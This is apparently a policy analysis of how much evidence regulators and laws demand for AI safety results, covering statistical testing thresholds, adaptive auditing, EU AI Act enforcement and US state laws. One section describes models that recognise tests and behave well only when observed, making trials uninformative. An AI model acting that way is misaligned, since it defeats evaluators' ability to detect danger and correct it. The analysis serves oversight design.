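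B is the benefit of releasing the model now, compared with what the developer would otherwise do. If the alternative is two more weeks of testing, B is only the value of having the model two weeks sooner, so the limit for skipping those tests is very strict. Similarly, L should count only the loss that withholding the model would prevent, which may be just part of the total if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

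The formula also shows why a developer's own judgement may be too lenient. Suppose L is 99B, but the developer would receive the whole benefit and bear only a tenth of the loss. Its limit would be 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent, while the limit for society is 1 percent. The developer could be honest about p and still release a model that others would want it to hold back.

The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how likely it thinks a model is to be dangerous before seeing the test results. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal standards are equivalent to requiring that the strength of the evidence exceed a threshold. A likelihood ratio measures that strength by comparing how probable the evidence would be under each of two explanations. Suppose the regulator initially gives a model a 10 percent chance of being dangerous,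 which is odds of 1 to 9, and will accept at most a 1 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. The test results must then be at least 11 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the regulator starts from even odds, the results must be at least 99 times as likely.

This rule applies to one finished model and ignores how developers will respond to the rule. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* argues that the best burden balances the harmful conduct it deters against the useful conduct it discourages, and that it can differ markedly from one based only on the probability of guilt. A strict limit might lead developers to train safer models, or to abandon useful ones. There is also no agreed value for L, though under this rule experts would at least know that L is what they disagree about. If their estimates range from 9B to 999B, the limit could be anything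 from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

### Presuming safety and presuming danger

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the null hypothesis is that an AI system complies with a rule, the auditor must find enough evidence to show that it doesn't. The burden of showing compliance falls on the system's provider if the null hypothesis is that the system breaks the rule.

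New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Regulations under the law call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify the null hypothesis. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, an employer has a reason to release as little data as possible, because a small sample will rarely overturn that presumption, whereas a presumption of bias gives the employer a reason to release plenty.

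Sample sizes show how much it matters who carries the burden of proof. Suppose testers send dangerous requests to a model and count a trial as a failure whenever its safeguard lets it answer. A regulator considers a failure rate of 1 percent or more unacceptable. The testers run 50 trials and see no failures.

If the regulator presumes safety, the presumption stands unless tests produce enough failures to overturn it. A safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time would get through 50 independent trials without a failure about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At the usual 5 percent significance level, it would take three failures in 50 to overturn the presumption. Two would not be enough, because a safeguard with a 1 percent failure rate would fail at least twice about 9 percent of the time.

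If the regulator presumes danger, the developer must run enough trials that a safeguard with a 1 percent failure rate would probably have failed at least once. For 95 percent confidence, it needs the smallest n for which

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which is 299. To show a failure rate below 0.1 percent, it would need 2,995 trials without a failure, and for 1 in 100,000 it would need about 300,000.

The 5 percent significance level also protects different people in the two tests. The level limits how often the regulator wrongly rejects an acceptable safeguard when presuming safety, and how often the regulator wrongly clears an unacceptable one when presuming danger. Presuming danger makes it harder for developers to get acceptable safeguards cleared. A safeguard that fails 0.5 percent of the time meets the regulator's standard, but has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without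 a failure. The developer could agree in advance to a longer test that allows a few failures, and allowing one would raise the number of trials to 473.

A 95 percent confidence level does not mean a 95 percent probability that the model is safe, and the 1 percent failure rate in this example is different from the 1 percent probability of danger in the error-cost rule. One way to connect the rate to the probability is to assume that the safeguard either never fails or fails 1 percent of the time. If the chance that it is the kind that fails is 10 percent before testing, 50 trials without a failure reduce that chance only to about 6 percent. Reducing it below 1 percent takes 239 trials without a failure, or 458 if the initial chance is 50 percent.

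### An audit that works like a series of bets

Auditors rarely choose all their trials in advance. They notice a weakness, try more cases like it, and stop when they have seen enough. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it invalidates ordinary statistical tests. An auditor who recalculates the result after every case, and stops once it looks significant, is certain to fail a sound system eventually. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that lets auditors choose cases as they go and stop at any point while still controlling the error rate.

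They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. Their method tests two opposing null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will reach a failure mode within a set number of cases, called the budget, and that its later cases will keep coming from groups that score below the threshold.

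Only the auditor bets. Suppose it starts with $1 and the threshold is 85 percent correct answers. Before each case, it picks a group of inputs that it suspects and bets that the system gets only 60 percent of them right. A wrong answer multiplies its money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, because wrong answers are that much more likely at 60 percent accuracy than at 85 percent. A right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

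If the system gets 85 percent right, these bets are fair, since 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 is about 1. If it does better than that, the auditor loses money on average. A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however she chooses her bets and whenever she stops. So if the auditor reaches $20, it can reject the null hypothesis that the system gets at least 85 percent right and report a failure mode, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Five wrong answers in ten cases would be enough, since the auditor would then have about $24.

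Passing an audit takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can build useful evidence against the auditor's null hypothesis before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing might still find something on the next case. Once the budget is spent, a second series of bets begins, on the system scoring above the threshold for the groups the auditor selects. With bets on 95 percent accuracy, 27 right answers in a row would turn $1 into $20. The audit ends when either series reaches $20. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so the chance of wrongly rejecting either one stays at 5 percent or less.

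An audit can also run out of cases before either series reaches $20. The method then gives no verdict, so a regulator would need a rule for deciding who loses.

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on simulated right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions. In some versions, the simulated system was weak in chemistry. They ran each version 100 times, with at most 250 cases per audit. Their best method updated its bets as results came in and spread them over different possible starting points, since an auditor may need a while to find a weakness. It detected failure modes more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could prove it in about 15 to 25 cases.

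The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor started with no information about which categories were weak but came to concentrate on them. The same betting method again performed best, except against an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

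The fixed-plan auditors in the first experiment often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were mathematically correct, because a pass shows only that this auditor's search would not have found the fault. Treating a pass as proof that the whole system is sound requires assuming that the auditor would eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists. Even then, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit. A developer that chose a weak auditor would get a valid certificate that provides very little evidence that the system is sound.

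Neither experiment involved a dangerous capability or a human auditor. Both looked for failure modes covering at least 5 percent of inputs, but requests for help with a weapon are likely to be a tiny share of what users ask. An audit for catastrophic misuse would have to sample only from dangerous requests, or look for much smaller groups of inputs with a larger budget.

### When the arithmetic fails

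All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the trials as it would in use. That assumption fails when elicitation is weak. If testers send 299 plainly worded requests and the safeguard blocks them all, they have good evidence about how it handles plainly worded requests, but almost none about how it would handle an attacker who spends a week looking for wording that gets through. More trials of the same kind would make the estimate for plainly worded requests more precise, but would add little evidence about such an attacker.

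Presuming danger can even make this worse, because it gives the developer a reason to run 299 trials but no reason to make them difficult. The developer should therefore also have to show that its testers tried hard enough, or let an outside body choose the trials.

A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem, even when the testers do everything well. Wasil and colleagues mentioned early signs of such recognition in 2024, and Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 suggest that it is now common. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases. It would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing 299 realistic trials without a failure. If it recognises nine trials in ten as tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 55 percent. If it recognises every trial and behaves well each time, a safe model and a dangerous one are equally likely to pass them all. The likelihood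 ratio is 1, so the regulator should be as worried after a million trials as before the first. Betting doesn't help either, because the auditor will keep losing money on a model that behaves well whenever it is tested.

Evidence from inside the model might help when its behaviour can't show whether it is deceptive. Wasil and colleagues suggest training some models to follow instructions only when they appear to be observed, mixing them with honest models that give identical answers, and checking whether the developer's tools can tell them apart. Suppose the tools flagged 90 percent of the deceptive models and 5 percent of the honest ones. An honest model would then be 9.5 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged (95 percent against 10 percent), so an unflagged result would lower the probability of deception from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. That is close to the 1 percent limit,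 but it holds only if a model that became deceptive by accident looks the same inside as one trained to deceive.

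## What can the European Commission demand when it doubts a reported result?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act splits the burden of proof between developers and their regulator. A developer must produce evidence about its model and show how it complies with the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the developer only after finding that it broke the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is called a "provider" in the Act.

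For all general-purpose models, Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build the model into their products, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers must evaluate these models, including by red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. A result such as "7 of 50" would be part of a developer's evidence that it had met Article 55.

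These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance. They need not retrain these models if that isn't feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information.

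### What a developer gains by following a code

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a developer's position depends on whether it follows a harmonised standard, a code of practice or neither.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with its duties as far as the standard covers them. If a standard called for ten attempts at each dangerous task and the developer made ten, the Commission would start by assuming that ten was enough. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the AI Office must first judge the standard suitable.

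Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the current code, which the EU published in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Act does not presume that developers who follow a code are compliant, but following one has a practical benefit. Orrick reports that the Commission's enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. A signatory would mostly have to show that it used the code's methods, and would less often have to defend the methods themselves.

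The code still leaves much open to dispute. In the preamble to its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This is a demanding standard of proof for a developer that prefers a simpler test, and one attempt at each of fifty tasks would rarely meet it.

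A developer that follows neither a standard nor a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the European Commission to assess. The Commission expects such developers to report how they intend to comply. This is the closest the Act comes to putting the burden of persuasion on developers. If the Commission is still unsure after reading the report whether one attempt per task was enough, the developer has arguably failed to demonstrate adequate means. Even so, the Commission would have to find intent or negligence before fining the developer, and it is still unclear how it would treat one whose only fault was an unconvincing explanation.

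### The search for an outside evaluator

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do this themselves. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations.

These evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with that access could rerun the fifty tasks on a version that seldom refuses and find out how many of the 43 failures came from lack of ability.

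The duty has two exceptions. Under one, a signatory need not bring in outsiders if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that the signatory must demonstrate the similarity, partly through comparable performance on benchmarks. This could be circular, because a developer that ran the benchmarks itself and chose which scores to submit would avoid outside testing by using results that outsiders might have corrected.

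The duty also lapses if the signatory can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Good evaluators are scarce, so such an exception is probably necessary, but the developer sets many of the terms that determine whether its search succeeds. If a developer offered evaluators only a few days just before a launch, as OpenAI offered SecureBio for Astra, every qualified evaluator might decline.

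To judge whether a developer's search for evaluators was reasonable, the AI Office would need to know whom the developer approached, when, and how much time, access and pay it offered. The Office could check this more easily than it could check for hidden test runs, because evaluators who declined would have copies of the invitations. Article 55 still applies if the search fails, so the developer must still do its own evaluation of the model.

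### From documents to the model

The AI Office prefers to start informally. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough.

The Commission's formal process usually starts with a request for documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must supply the information. Its lawyers may reply for it, but it remains responsible for what they send.

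How the Commission words a request could determine whether it discovers selective reporting. Suppose the developer ran the fifty tasks ten times and published the lowest score. If the Commission requests "the records supporting the published result", the developer could send one complete and accurate set of transcripts and leave out the other nine. A request for every run on those tasks, including abandoned runs and runs with other tools or versions of the model, would cover all ten. An incomplete reply would then itself be an infringement.

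Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do so to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission doesn't have to find the developer's documents insufficient before an evaluation for systemic risk.

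A new test could expose weak elicitation, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had already seen a worse result and left it out. The AI Office would still need the developer's records to check that.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If, during a dialogue, the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

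Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 deals with the EU representatives of foreign developers), but oddly, it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If the AI Office concluded that a developer had tested badly, but found no serious risk in its own evaluation, the Commission would have no obvious power under the wording of Article 93 to order a better test. It could still pursue a fine for infringing Article 55, and the threat of a fine might be enough to get the developer to rerun the test.

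### Access up to the weights

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and source code but leaves the details to later legislation. The Commission supplied those details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

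The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. With the weights and hosting infrastructure, its testers could check whether customers are now using the model that the developer tested, which outsiders can rarely do.

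The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. A usage limit could impede it even if the developer grants access. For example, a test with ten attempts at each of fifty tasks requires 500 attempts, which would take 25 days if the developer allowed only 20 a day. The Commission can prevent this by specifying minimum speed and capacity when it requests access.

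The Commission may require the developer to disable logs that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the testers' prompts might adjust its safeguards to block them, or train its next model on them. But the same logs might help the developer detect a theft of its weights, and would give it an independent record if it later disputed the result. Because the requirement extends only to what the evaluation needs, the developer can keep other security logs, although the two sides may disagree about which logs it must disable.

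The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the experts share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban on such contracts would have excluded many experienced evaluators, because those who test models before release usually do so under an agreement with the developer.

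Developers can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The developer therefore carries the burden of persuasion, and the standard of proof is high. The Commission may also remove an expert if a change in circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt, or if they fail to keep confidential information secure.

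### Who has to prove an infringement?

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, and for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion the limit is €600 million. The Commission must find that the developer, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of the following:

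- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation

A developer that withholds nine of ten requested runs can therefore be fined even if its model is safe and its testing was otherwise good. To show that the answer was incomplete, the Commission needs evidence that the other runs existed, that its request covered them, and that the developer was at least negligent in leaving them out. This is much easier than showing that the testing itself infringed Article 55, for which the Commission would have to establish what adequate testing required and that the developer fell short.

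If a developer refuses to produce its transcripts, the Commission can fine it and test the model itself. But Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act don't require the Commission to presume that the transcripts were damning. The EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, lets courts presume that a product is defective when a defendant withholds evidence. Under the AI Act, the developer therefore bears a burden of production, enforced by fines, but the Commission must still establish the infringement.

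The Act and the implementing regulation don't specify how convincing the Commission's proof must be for a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can act on less proof. Before opening proceedings, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement. A prima facie finding is one that the evidence supports at first sight, before a full examination. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the power to make it appears in the implementing regulation and not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act.

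Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit written observations and supporting evidence. The observations may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, though it can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons beforehand. Three weeks is enough to send existing transcripts but may be too short to repeat a long uplift trial, so a developer that kept poor records would struggle to produce the missing evidence at this stage.

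The developer may also see the Commission's evidence, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets redacted. In most cases, its outside lawyers and technical experts can see the whole unredacted file, provided they don't share its contents with the developer. This right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents.

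Companies may be tempted to mark everything as secret, but the Commission can require them to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. This rule only affects who else may see a document that the Commission already has. An unsupported confidentiality claim doesn't count as evidence that the model is dangerous.

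The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, normally up to ten years in total, so developers have reason to keep their test records for a long time. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete or misleading information. A developer can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine, but the court can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

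### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

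According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. But Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. These reports may combine two groups of recipients, so it isn't clear how many developers had to answer questions about their safety tests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not identify the recipients.

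Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems (as distinct from the models inside them), companies don't have to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply.

A request doesn't establish that a developer did anything wrong. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings against a developer or fined one under these rules. Nor had it published a finding on whether any developer's reported safety result was accurate or complete. The powers are only four months old, so this record is weak evidence of how strictly the Commission will use them.

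The Commission's ability to run its own tests is also new. In September it was still working on secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

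The Commission has also opened channels for tips. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain if they think its developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice that a model behaves worse in use than its system card suggests, but they won't have the developer's test logs. Employees, who may know of results that the developer left out, can use a separate whistleblower tool.

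## What must developers show under American state laws and voluntary pledges?

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish information about their safety tests. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 California added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about the people who check AI systems. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

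| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who checks it | Penalty if evidence is missing or false | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of test results with each release | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
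| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit report | An outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | A state-approved verifier, if the developer hires one | None for the developer | January 2027, with criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
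| California AB 1405 | Nothing; the duties fall on auditors | A state agency oversees the auditors | The auditor can lose its registration | January 2029 |
| White House accord | Whatever it chooses to share with an outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator | None | Signed September 2026 |

### What the three disclosure laws have in common

California's SB 53 served as the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's SB 315 takes many of its core obligations from the California and New York laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York replaced much of its own text with California's. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties apply only to developers with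 annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes they list include expert-level help with making a biological weapon. By the time it releases a model, the developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card.

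Under the state laws, a developer could probably summarize a result as just "7 of 50". The laws don't require transcripts, elicitation settings or the number of runs. Developers with less revenue don't have to publish results, since their reports cover only matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

What a developer must do to follow its framework also depends on how the developer words it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic's promise of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise of them "when available and feasible". A state would struggle to prove that a developer had broken either promise. A framework that specified the tests, the number of attempts and the passing scores would be much easier to enforce, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against including such detail.

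All three laws ban a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An attorney general who sues would normally have to prove that a statement was false or misleading. The laws don't specify who must prove good faith, though American courts often require the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies.

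The ban can cover half-truths. A developer would be making a false statement if it claimed that none of its biology tests raised concerns while it held a worrying result. A violation is harder to prove when a developer reports one genuine score and omits another, because the state must show that the omission made the published statement misleading.

The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, Illinois' maximum fine for a repeat violation is 0.015 percent of revenue, compared with 3 percent under the EU's AI Act. None of the three laws makes release depend on a good test result, so a developer could publish an alarming score and release the model the same day.

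### New York's lost replication rule

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required much better records. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to record the specific tests and results used in their mandatory assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The bill also banned developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions and from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

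Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the original article. Its transparency section contains no rule on replicating tests. Developers must keep information that they redact from a published document for five years, but this requirement doesn't cover tests that they never put in a document.

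The amended ban on false statements no longer mentions omissions, but it also no longer requires proof that the developer knew its statement was false. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the figure Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives for the amended law.

The replication rule would not have exposed selective reporting by itself. It required developers to keep the records but not to publish them, and the only document the bill expressly entitled officials to see was the safety protocol. An outsider with the records could have repeated the procedure, but could not have known whether the developer had tried several procedures first. The rule would mainly have helped an investigator who already suspected something, because it would have preserved the evidence.

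### Does the Illinois auditor check the results?

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying solely on developers' own documents to "independent verification". That phrase fairly describes how the law treats a developer's conduct, but it may lead readers to expect more checking of test results than the law requires.

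The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires developers to follow their framework, publish summaries of results and avoid materially false or misleading statements. An auditor can hardly conclude that a developer met the last two duties without comparing at least some published results with the underlying records. Checking the accuracy of the results is therefore arguably part of the audit, although the act does not name it as a separate task.

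The act doesn't require the auditor to rerun a test, rescore transcripts or judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether a score of 7 out of 50 is a good reason to call the risk low. A developer can therefore comply by following a weak framework and reporting the score correctly.

The depth of the audit depends on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still unsettled for AI. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but would also make rechecking thousands of pages of transcripts slow.

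Whether an auditor can catch an omitted test depends on where the auditor starts. Suppose a developer ran 40 tests and published 39. An auditor who picks ten tests from the system card and traces them back to the transcripts may find all ten accurate, but cannot discover the missing one. An auditor who picks ten tests at random from a full record of the developer's computer use, and looks for each in the card, has a one in four chance of finding it. Financial auditors check in both directions to catch invented entries as well as missing ones, but SB 315 doesn't tell AI auditors to trace tests from the developer's records to the card.

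The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the method and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a reader could tell whether that included test records or only policies. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must send the redacted copy to the state. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

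SB 315 also requires developers to supply their summaries of results in a machine-readable format, a requirement meant, according to the act, to make model claims easier to verify. Outside researchers could then write a short program to list every test that was in a developer's previous report but is missing from its new one, though the program would not detect tests the developer never published.

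### California's optional verifiers

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. California's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for them by January 2028. Developers don't have to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

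Earlier drafts offered developers substantial legal protection for taking part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an early draft made certification an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant win even if the injured person proves her case. A developer sued over an injury could have escaped liability by showing that the model was certified at the time. The next draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

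Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The approved version contains neither provision, so verified developers get no presumption and no defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to the jury, which decides how much weight to give it.

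This change makes selective reporting less rewarding. Under the earlier drafts, a developer might have shown a verifier only its favourable tests, then used the certificate against an injured person who had no access to the others. But developers now also have less reason to hire a verifier at all, though insurers or large customers might still insist on one.

The legislature also narrowed the definition of a covered audit. An earlier draft defined it as an assessment of whether a model meets minimum safety, reliability or security requirements, whereas the final definition covers the internal controls and processes that state law requires of developers. A verifier may still test a model if a developer asks.

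AB 1405 regulates the auditors who perform covered audits. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must contain the results and the documents needed to show their basis. It must also describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

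The rule on gaps discourages auditors from presenting a partial review as complete. If a developer's refusal to hand over its biology transcripts left a material gap, the report would have to mention the refusal. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The registration duty also may not apply to the Illinois audits, since it appears to concern audits of compliance with California law.

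### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company merely for failing to hire an auditor, though a company that falsely claimed to have one might face an ordinary deception case.

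The pledge also leaves the terms of outside evaluations to each company. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with developers or for what their reports include. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

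Anthropic and OpenAI have made more specific promises outside the accord. Their chief executives have committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes. This access could produce much better evidence than the accord's wording requires, but either company can withdraw its promise.

The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because it is a voluntary pledge to work with an "auditor or evaluator" and doesn't require independent audits. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if that document requires independent audits.

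### One omitted biology test

Suppose a developer runs two sets of 50 biology tasks before releasing a model. The model completes 7 tasks in the first set and 30 in the second. In the system card, the developer reports only the first result and calls the risk low.

If the developer's framework names both sets, leaving out the second would breach all three disclosure laws, because the summary must cover the assessments made under the framework. But in California and New York, no official routinely compares the card with the developer's records, so the attorney general would need a tip to discover the omission.

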